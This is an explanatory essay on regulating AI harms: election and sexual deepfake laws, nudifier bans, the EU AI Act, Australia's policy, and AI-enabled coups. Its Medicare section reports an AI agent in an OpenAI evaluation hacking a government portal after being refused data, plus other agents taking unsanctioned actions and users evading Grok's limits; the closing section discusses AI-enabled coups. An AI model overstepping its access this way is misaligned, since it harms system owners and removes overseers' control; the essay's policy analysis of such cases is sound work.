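A bank can block a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a cloned voice prompted it, but many deepfakes do harm without any payment to stop. A fake recording can lose a candidate votes, and a fake nude picture can make a schoolgirl afraid to go to class. Legislators have written technology-specific rules for both problems. American courts have blocked several of the election rules, while criminal laws against sharing fake sexual images have spread widely.

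An election deepfake usually does harm by fooling voters, so a clear label removes much of its effect. A label doesn't help the person depicted in a sexual deepfake, because the image humiliates her even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### California's election laws

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on election deepfakes that were soon challenged in court. AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove fakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). AB 2839 applied to people who distributed the fakes. A third law, AB 2355, requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list it among the blocked laws in June 2026.

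Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan", sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. That July he had posted a mock campaign advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one, and Newsom denounced it.

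In August 2025, a court blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with an older and more general law, Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). The judge, John Mendez, therefore did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

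Mendez struck down AB 2839 later the same month, this time on free speech grounds. A state that restricts political speech because of its content must show a compelling reason and prove that no less restrictive measure would work. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason, and the state could point to real cases. But he found in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that the law went much too far.

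AB 2839 punished a fake that could harm a candidate but allowed an equally false one that flattered the same candidate, so it favoured one viewpoint over another. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even if it had deceived nobody, whereas only the injured person can sue for defamation. Parody was exempt if it carried a label, but on many videos the label would have filled the screen, which Mendez thought would "kill the joke".

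He also reasoned that people whose reputations suffer from a fake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or breach of copyright, and that a state should use such laws before it restricts speech. American free speech law thus requires legislators to try general safeguards first. These safeguards may work too slowly, because a defamation case can last years and a fake may appear two days before the vote. California's expert argued that such material spreads too fast for governments to counter. Mendez preferred the other side's evidence that fact-checking tools were already handling it, and he named Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, as one of them.

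### Other states

More than 30 states have passed laws on political deepfakes, according to the PJ Media opinion piece *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026). Montana's 2025 law restricts them in the 60 days before an election. A conservative group led by a former legislator, Dan Bartel, had sent voters altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing badges with their preferred pronouns. The group sued while Montana's election regulator was considering three complaints about the mailers. The regulator dismissed the complaints because the mailers counted as satire. The group continued its lawsuit, fearing trouble over later mailers.

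In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, found that the Montana law probably violated free speech. Its definition of a deepfake included an intent to injure a candidate's reputation, so it was biased towards flattering fakes, as California's was. She blocked enforcement only against Bartel and his group, so the law still applies to everyone else in Montana. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) explains that she did this because the Supreme Court has limited orders that protect people outside a case.

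Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law has so far survived challenges without a ruling on whether it violates free speech. It criminalises spreading a realistic fake of somebody without their consent within 90 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with a state legislator, Mary Franson, who had shared the Harris video without a label. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the federal appeals court's February decision against a preliminary injunction. Kohls could not sue because a video labelled as parody was not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months and had voted for the law herself. X also lost an early ruling in its challenge to the statute, for lack of standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X's Preemption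 Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails*.

### A robocall and a law from 1991

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to save their vote for November, although people who vote in a primary can also vote in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The calls appeared to come from the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

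The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which Congress wrote with telemarketers' machines in mind, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled on 8 February 2024, 18 days after Kramer's calls, that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Act. His message was also prerecorded, so the Act would have applied even if a human impressionist had recorded it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, since those play no recording.

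The largest penalty came under a separate general law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans displaying a false number to defraud or harm people. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under it. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls and wrongly vouched for the number, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. Lingo was a chokepoint because a carrier that verifies who is entitled to a number can stop a call without listening to it.

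New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. In a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, a federal court ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. He said publicly that he would not pay.

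The telephone laws therefore applied within weeks and without amendment, but the money came from a company that needs the regulator's goodwill, and Kramer has largely escaped punishment. The laws would also not have covered the same recording on social media.

### How much of the deception needed AI

In their December 2024 essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan tested the common prediction that AI would flood that year's elections with falsehoods. They examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections and found that 39 were not meant to deceive. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest, and a candidate with laryngitis used software to read out typed answers in his own voice.

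Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing something similar to each deceptive case with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an education group, in which crude fakes such as misleadingly edited clips were about seven times as common as AI-generated ones. They concluded that political falsehoods depend mainly on people wanting to believe them, and that making them cheaper to produce changes little.

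The study has limits. *Wired* listed only cases that somebody had noticed, so the most successful fakes may be missing. The cost of a fake also doesn't measure its effect on voters, and the tools of 2024 are now out of date.

Some later cases still fit the finding. Montana's altered mailers from 2026 were printed pictures that anyone who can use a photo editor could have made. In October 2025 the Republican party's Senate campaign committee published an advert in which an AI version of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer spoke words he had said to a print reporter. A small label disclosed the use of AI. Only the footage was false, so a law that defines a deepfake by whether the person said the words may not cover the advert.

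A case from Ireland fits less well. Days before the presidential election of October 2025, a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. The video imitated well-known journalists as well as the candidate, which could hardly have been done for a few hundred dollars without AI. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it, and she won easily. Quick denials worked for a candidate with a large lead, but the case doesn't show what would happen in a close race.

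Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly left sexual images out of their conclusion and counted them among the real dangers of synthetic media.

### Why older laws missed fabricated pictures

Most American states made it a crime to share intimate pictures without consent before AI could generate such pictures. Legislators had in mind a former partner who posts a real photograph, so they often defined an intimate image as one that shows the victim's own body or was taken when the victim expected privacy. A fake made from a holiday photograph meets neither condition, because the body isn't the victim's and she may have posted the original photograph herself.

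Other general laws fit no better, so the problem lies in the law itself and not only in its enforcement. Defamation is hard to prove against a website that openly advertises its pictures as fakes, because the site is not making a false statement about anyone. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so the person pictured may have no claim.

By October 2025, 44 states had a criminal penalty for sharing intimate images without consent, but only 20 had specifically criminalised sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). The most common new proposals widened the existing offence.

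Congress did the same nationally in the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. The definition covers forgeries made with AI or any other software, including photo editors. Publishing an intimate image of an adult carries a sentence of up to two years in prison.

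Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This resembles the duty in AB 2655, which California could not impose because a federal statute overrode it. Congress can make exceptions to that statute. Civil liberties groups object that platforms with 48 hours to decide will delete lawful pictures to be safe, and that the Act does little to deter false requests. These are serious objections, but a mistaken removal under the Act does less damage than mistakenly removing political speech in the week before a vote.

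### Grok

In late December 2025 X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs of other people, and many asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report by 444. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear and swimwear, so not all of the images were nudes.

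Regulators first used existing laws. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ireland's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated X under the Online Safety Act but said it could not investigate the making of images in the separate Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots. The Act applies broadly to what people share with each other but leaves a gap where a user interacts only with a chatbot.

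X announced restrictions in January, within weeks of the first complaints. It limited the feature to paying subscribers and blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing in some countries. In May, *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reported that users were still getting round the limits with cleverly worded requests. The existing laws probably added to the pressure on X, although bad publicity and the threat of national bans would have done so too.

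### Banning the tool

European lawmakers concluded that these laws acted too late. Heinz and Batista Cabanas explain that the Digital Services Act mostly requires platforms to act once they know about illegal content, and that a 2024 directive on violence against women criminalises sexual deepfakes but does not target the apps. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told them that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so lawmakers were acting against the technology.

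The resulting ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the wording, which forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems sold to make such material and those sold without reasonable safety measures against it. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

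The table compares the three approaches for pictures of an adult who has not consented.

| What happened | Older intimate-image laws | Take It Down Act | EU ban on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former partner posts a real nude photograph | Usually a crime | A crime | Does not apply |
| He posts a realistic fake made in a photo editor | Often not a crime | A crime | Does not apply |
| He posts a realistic fake made with AI | Often not a crime | A crime | The AI supplier may be liable |
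| He makes the AI fake and shows nobody | Not a crime | Not a crime | The AI supplier may be liable |
| He posts an AI picture of her in a bikini | Not a crime | Not a crime | Probably does not apply |

The result in the last row is odd, because pictures of that kind helped cause the scandal. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. A rule written in response to one incident can still miss much of what happened if legislators define the harm narrowly, but a wide definition would cover ordinary holiday pictures.

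Enforcement has started slowly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the biggest nudifier sites still online the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones, according to UA.News. Demand is high. Together, 181 such sites averaged more than 40 million visitors a month last winter, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue research cited by 444.

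Most nudifier users reach these services through a few large companies, which are easier to find than the sites' owners. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A campaigner from the human rights group Witness wants payment companies included too. The specific ban makes nudifiers plainly illegal, and the general law gives regulators a way to cut off access to them. Neither law reaches somebody who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer.

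Minnesota passed an American version of the ban in May 2026, by 197 votes to 1. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show, with penalties of up to $500,000. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued days before the law took effect on 1 August. It called the law an overbroad ban on speech "and the tools of visual expression", according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. A district judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold during the appeal, in a single sentence that gave no reasons. The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reports that xAI says Grok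 already has strong protections, and that the company has begun suing users who evade them.

### When a rule should name the technology

The case for banning a tool depends a good deal on its other uses. A service that only undresses people in photographs has hardly any legitimate use, since adults who consent can take the pictures themselves. Voice cloning and video generation have many legitimate uses, as half of the 78 election cases show. General image generators are harder to judge, because the same model can produce birthday cards and fake nudes. The EU allows such a generator if it has reasonable safeguards. The law firm TaylorWessing, quoted by 444, warns that an ordinary generator without them could fall under the ban. What counts as reasonable is still uncertain, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

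How easily people could make the same fakes without AI also matters. Suppose a skilled editor needs half an hour to fake one nude picture by hand. Three million pictures would take 1.5 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 750 people. Blocking the tool can therefore prevent most of the harm if users cannot easily switch to another. A dishonest political campaign, by contrast, may need only one convincing recording and can hire an impressionist to make it, so a ban on AI fakes prevents much less.

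The law had a gap for sexual images, but closing it did not require naming AI. Widening the existing offence covered forged images however they were made, and this should come first. However, the police must still find whoever posted the picture, often an anonymous stranger or a classmate, and the offence applies only after publication. A ban on tools built specifically to make fake nude images is a justified addition because it can take effect before publication and has fewer, larger targets.

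Free speech carries different weight in the two areas. A rule based on the consent of the person pictured applies to flattering and insulting images alike. Courts have accepted such restrictions, and Minnesota's own supreme court upheld the state's older offence of sharing intimate images in 2020. Courts have not yet decided whether to accept a ban on the tool as well. European legislators have more freedom here. The EU has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mendez, by contrast, thought a compulsory label on satire violated the satirist's rights.

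For American elections, Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one limited to provably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Such a law would not need to mention AI. It could cover a leaflet as well as a call like the one in New Hampshire, provided the message was clearly false and not merely bad advice. A legislature could try adding false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, which would cover a video like the Irish one. The law would still not cover Montana's pride flags, and candidates would have to answer those themselves or sue for defamation.

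## The EU's AI law and Australia's reliance on existing law

The ban on nudification tools is an amendment to the EU's AI Act, a law that mostly regulates what people use AI for. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Australia considered similar binding rules but decided to rely mainly on existing laws. In 2026, the EU postponed a large part of its Act, and the Australian government began preparing a dedicated law after an AI agent broke into one of its websites.

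### Rules for uses

The AI Act treats an AI system as a product that must be safe before anyone sells it in the EU. Its definition of AI covers machine learning and programs that reason from hand-written rules, but not the simplest software. AI companies and the member states' governments had argued for a narrower definition based on machine learning.

A supplier's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for a low score. Suppliers of chatbots must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Suppliers of most other systems, such as spam filters, have no new duties.

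The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. These include AI that forms part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a lift, and AI used in sensitive areas such as education, recruitment, policing and migration. AI used in a sensitive area is exempt if it does only a narrow clerical task that does not affect the decision. A language model counts as high-risk when an employer's software uses it to rank job applicants, but not when a cookery website uses it to suggest recipes.

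The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, keep technical records, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. The Act leaves the required level of accuracy to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, where people from industry do most of the work. A supplier that follows their standards can claim to comply with the Act, often based on its own assessment.

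The standards were not ready in time. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The Commission had proposed the delay, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply without standards. In the meantime, a job applicant wrongly rejected by software can still use older laws on discrimination and data protection.

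### Rules for models

The 2021 proposal assumed that each AI system had an intended use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, could write a poem or a legal letter, so the Act's drafters had no obvious category for it. France, Germany and Italy opposed special duties for the models behind such products, arguing that the Act was meant to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself.

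Legislators settled on two tiers of duties. Every supplier of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation and instructions, publish a summary of the training data, and follow EU copyright law. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the supplier must also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks this reveals, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

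The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this threshold in under 12 days. The number is easy to check and is available before anyone uses the model, but it doesn't directly measure how dangerous the model is. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 by one that took 0.25 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can put a smaller model into the stricter tier.

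### Did naming the technology help?

A study of nine policy documents from the making of the Act, including the final text, examined whether technology neutrality had made the Act more future-proof. It considered whether the Act could cover new systems, whether it helped regulators anticipate risks, and whether its enforcement was likely to last. The broad definition of AI helped with coverage, but so did the special rules for general-purpose models, which departed from neutrality. Without those rules, the Act would already have been badly out of date.

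The study found neutral wording less helpful for anticipating risks. Suppliers have to manage only risks that are "reasonably foreseeable", and firms that assess their own products have a reason to under-report the dangers. On enforcement, the study supported the Commission's power to update parts of the Act but raised the concern that such changes bypass elected legislators. A parliament at least has to revisit laws that name a technology when that technology changes.

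This reasoning depends heavily on treating wide coverage as a sign that a law is future-proof. A law can cover every model and still prevent little harm, and the study acknowledges that the Act's real resilience will depend on enforcement. The documents also cannot show how well duties that had not yet begun would work.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models name a class of technology, but they apply whatever the model is for. That makes them more general than the high-risk rules in the respect that mattered after ChatGPT. Only the compute threshold is specific in the way that critics of technology-specific law usually fear. The study therefore supports adding a category that the drafters missed more than it supports naming technologies as a general policy.

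The 2026 delay is stronger evidence for its conclusion. The technology-neutral duties were delayed because standards were not ready, while the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing them a year later. This difference may be partly because a few dozen large companies are easier to supervise than the many thousands of firms that sell or use high-risk systems.

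### The case for regulating uses and consequences

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. Software that screens tenants and software that scores borrowers raise similar questions about fairness and the right to an explanation, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts or produce computer code, where the worries are unsuitable material, breached confidences and security flaws respectively. A rule for the whole model has to ignore these differences and rely on what all the model's uses share, such as the amount of computation. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad but "shallow".

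General-purpose models are also harder to test. The developer of a tool that predicts loan defaults can check it on past borrowers whose outcomes are known. A general-purpose model has no single right answer to check against, so evaluators give it sample problems, and success on those may be a poor guide to its performance in real work.

Some legislators have also copied rules from one kind of AI to the other. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that requires disclosure of the owners of the data and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank could list the factors in its credit model, but the developer of a chatbot trained on enormous amounts of text could not do the same. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments regulate uses and consequences, use technical measures such as compute only sparingly, and consider every point at which somebody could prevent a given harm.

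EU law on genetically modified organisms shows how a rule about method can go wrong. Under a 2001 directive, a plant's legal status depends on how the breeder changed its genes. A breeder who inserts a gene in the laboratory needs authorisation before selling the seed, but one who exposes seeds to radiation or chemicals and selects the useful mutations does not, because the directive exempts that older technique. Companies could therefore sell weedkiller-resistant crops without authorisation if they had produced the trait by an exempt method. A French farmers' union objected that the risks from such crops were the same whichever method was used.

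In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that newer methods of causing mutations, such as gene editing, did not share the exemption given to older ones. Two plants with the same mutation can therefore fall under different rules, and an inspector may not be able to tell them apart. A rule about the trait would treat both alike, but officials would have to decide which traits are risky, a harder question than which technique the breeder used. Developers could similarly avoid the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by stopping a training run just short of it.

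### Australia's choice

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would have resembled the EU's high-risk rules. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, recommended pausing this work until the government had looked for gaps in existing law. The Commission thought AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, since it could hold back useful investment and existing laws already covered many of the harms. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out.

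Under that plan, the government would handle even major AI incidents through "existing processes and frameworks", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The Australian Government (2026), replying to a Senate committee on AI, promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". Each minister would adapt the laws in their own field. The Attorney-General's Department lists the communications minister as responsible for a legal duty on digital companies to design their services safely, and the Attorney-General as responsible for reforming privacy law.

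This arrangement suits AI that does a specific job. The medicines regulator knows more about medical devices than a new AI agency would, and the aviation regulator knows more about aircraft. Greg Sadler, the lead author of an expert assessment of Australian law, accepted this in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). But he objected that no regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. Most of the 64 experts he consulted found current law inadequate for all five threats they considered. He also argued that Australian businesses could not manage risks built into a model by its developer, and compared making them responsible to asking drivers to install their own airbags.

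Expert opinion is weak evidence of what will go wrong. The experts' top priority was models that help people carry out attacks, but within a year Australia had to deal with an attack that no one had requested.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an AI agent researched public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute and turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

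The portal let visitors request reports through a public form. The agent found a way to run commands on the server through this form, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, created a small test file, and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. The portal was an old system, separate from the one that holds individual claims. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

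OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs that it began after OpenAI's agents attacked several other companies' systems in July. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and told the national cyber defence agency. Word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

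The government did not learn of the intrusion for 83 days. OpenAI was unaware of it for the first 54 and spent the other 29 investigating and preparing its report. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by 26 days, or more if it had also led OpenAI to look sooner. Services Australia could also have shortened the delay if its own systems had noticed the intruder in June.

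### Which existing duties fit

Several Australian laws deal with data breaches and hacking, but none clearly required OpenAI to do anything after the breach. The law firm Sparke Helmore had examined some of them a few weeks before the news came out, in response to the July incidents. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) describes the duty to report ransom payments.

| Existing law | Who has the duty or can commit the offence | Why it fits the breach poorly |
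|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect personal information | The organisation that holds it | The agent reached only aggregate statistics, and the duty would have fallen on Services Australia |
| Duty to notify data breaches | The organisation whose data somebody accessed | No personal information is known to have leaked |
| Duty to report ransom payments within 72 hours | Larger businesses and infrastructure operators that pay | Nobody demanded money |
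| Right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy | Anyone who invades it intentionally or recklessly | No individual's privacy was invaded |
| Offence of unauthorised access to restricted data | Anyone who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised | No person is known to have intended it |

The breach notice rules would have fit badly even if the agent had copied patient records. Services Australia, the victim, would have had to tell the patients but did not know about the intrusion, while OpenAI knew but had no such duty. Placing the duty on the victim makes sense for ordinary hacking, because hackers will not report themselves, but an AI developer that finds a breach in its own logs may be the only party able to give a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notifying was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to CNA's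 *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The computer offences should be a better match. Parliament added them to the Criminal Code in 2001, and AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* says they were drafted to be technology-neutral, with a focus on intent and outcome. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that they can also apply to conduct abroad that causes harm in Australia, so in principle they could apply to OpenAI even though it is an American company. An intrusion by an AI agent has the outcome these offences require but may not have the intent.

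Suppose a researcher gives an agent the same task on three different days. On Monday she tells it to break into the portal if it has to, which is an ordinary crime even though the tool is unusual. On Tuesday she sees it probing the server for weaknesses and lets it continue. A prosecutor could argue that she intended the break-in because she knew what was about to happen. On Wednesday she goes home, and nobody reads the log until August. The agent breaks in as before, but it is hard to identify anyone who intended it. A developer that relies on lack of intent as a defence is therefore safer if its staff do not monitor the agent.

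The related offences leave the same gap. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 308D Crimes Act 1900* sets out the offence of modifying data to cause impairment. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the accused must have known that the modification was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have been aware of the test file when the agent created it, and the file does not seem to have impaired anything.

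A company can be guilty of a crime in Australia, and a court may find its intent in a corporate culture that tolerated the conduct. A prosecutor could try to show that staff caused the intrusion by launching the agent and that the company tolerated agents that forced their way past obstacles. This seems difficult for the June intrusion, which happened before the company's other incidents came to light, and easier for a later case. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that agents took unsanctioned action against the outside world in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. A developer that ignored such figures would look reckless, but the offence of unauthorised access requires intent.

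Prosecutors may instead charge the person closest to the incident. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts that after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, American prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. In the Medicare case, the person closest might be a junior researcher who typed a harmless question.

Opinion in Australia was divided. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told TimesLIVE in *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences because a prosecutor would have to attribute intent or knowledge to the people behind the agent. The question has not reached a court. The news aggregator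 HeadTopics reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a prosecution is therefore partly a matter of enforcement and does not prove that the law has a gap.

### What Australia proposes

On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties". The regulator would act against developers that breach security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

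One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. Walsh thinks reasonable steps in June could have been as simple as disconnecting the test computer from the internet, although an agent that researches public spending online needs some access.

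Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, so the method is not specific to AI. A legislature could also word the new offence neutrally, so that it applies to any company whose automated system breaks into a computer. That version would cover a firm that downloads an open-weight model, gives it passwords and tools, and leaves it running, whereas the offence the review describes applies only to the company that developed the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would go further for known risks and make people who deploy agents strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of intent or carelessness. That would be harsh on a small business that had no practical way to foresee what the agent would do.

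Severe penalties might also discourage developers from searching their records. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it chose to review old runs, and another company might decide it was safer not to look. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. Another recommendation is for the government to consider mandatory reporting within a set time. The two work best together, since protection gives a company a reason to look and a deadline stops it from delaying its report after a discovery. A deadline that runs from discovery would not affect a company that never looks, so the regulator would also need the power to require monitoring.

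The EU's Act might not have dealt with this breach much better. Research on public spending is not one of its high-risk uses. Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents, but it is doubtful whether that duty covers an unreleased model in an internal test, or an intrusion that Albanese called minor. The Act's requirement to evaluate a model and reduce its risks is more useful, because it applies before any harm occurs and does not depend on intent.

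The case also exposes a weakness in rules based on uses, because the agent's assigned use was harmless and the trouble came from how it behaved when a website refused it. Wang and colleagues could reply that their advice extends to everything that might have prevented the harm, including the server that accepted commands from strangers. The Australian review also covered this, recommending that agencies shut down or isolate systems that do not need to be online. The minister responsible for Services Australia has asked the agency to move the portal's data to a better-protected government site, which should also help protect the data from human intruders.

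## Checks on government power that depend on people

Australia's computer offences fit the Medicare breach badly because they assume that a person intended the break-in. Constitutional limits on rulers also depend on people, because officials have to be able to refuse orders. A president who wants to jail opponents needs clerks to draw up the lists, police officers to make the arrests and guards to lock the cells. Any of them may refuse, stall or call a journalist. If AI systems did this work, that check would be weaker even if the constitution stayed the same.

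Lessig observed that online sellers lost a shopkeeper's ability to see that a customer was a child. Technology can similarly remove the officials who could refuse an order, and most general safeguards need such people to work.

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Several commanders refused their orders, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, says the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

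*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that officials sometimes resist a president because their values differ from the president's, they have their own duty to obey the law, and they lack much of the president's legal protection. An AI system built only to obey would have no career or liberty to lose. One such system might also do the work of a whole department, so it could do more damage than a single bad official.

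### Three routes to a coup

The most detailed account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI would let a leader do without most of those people.

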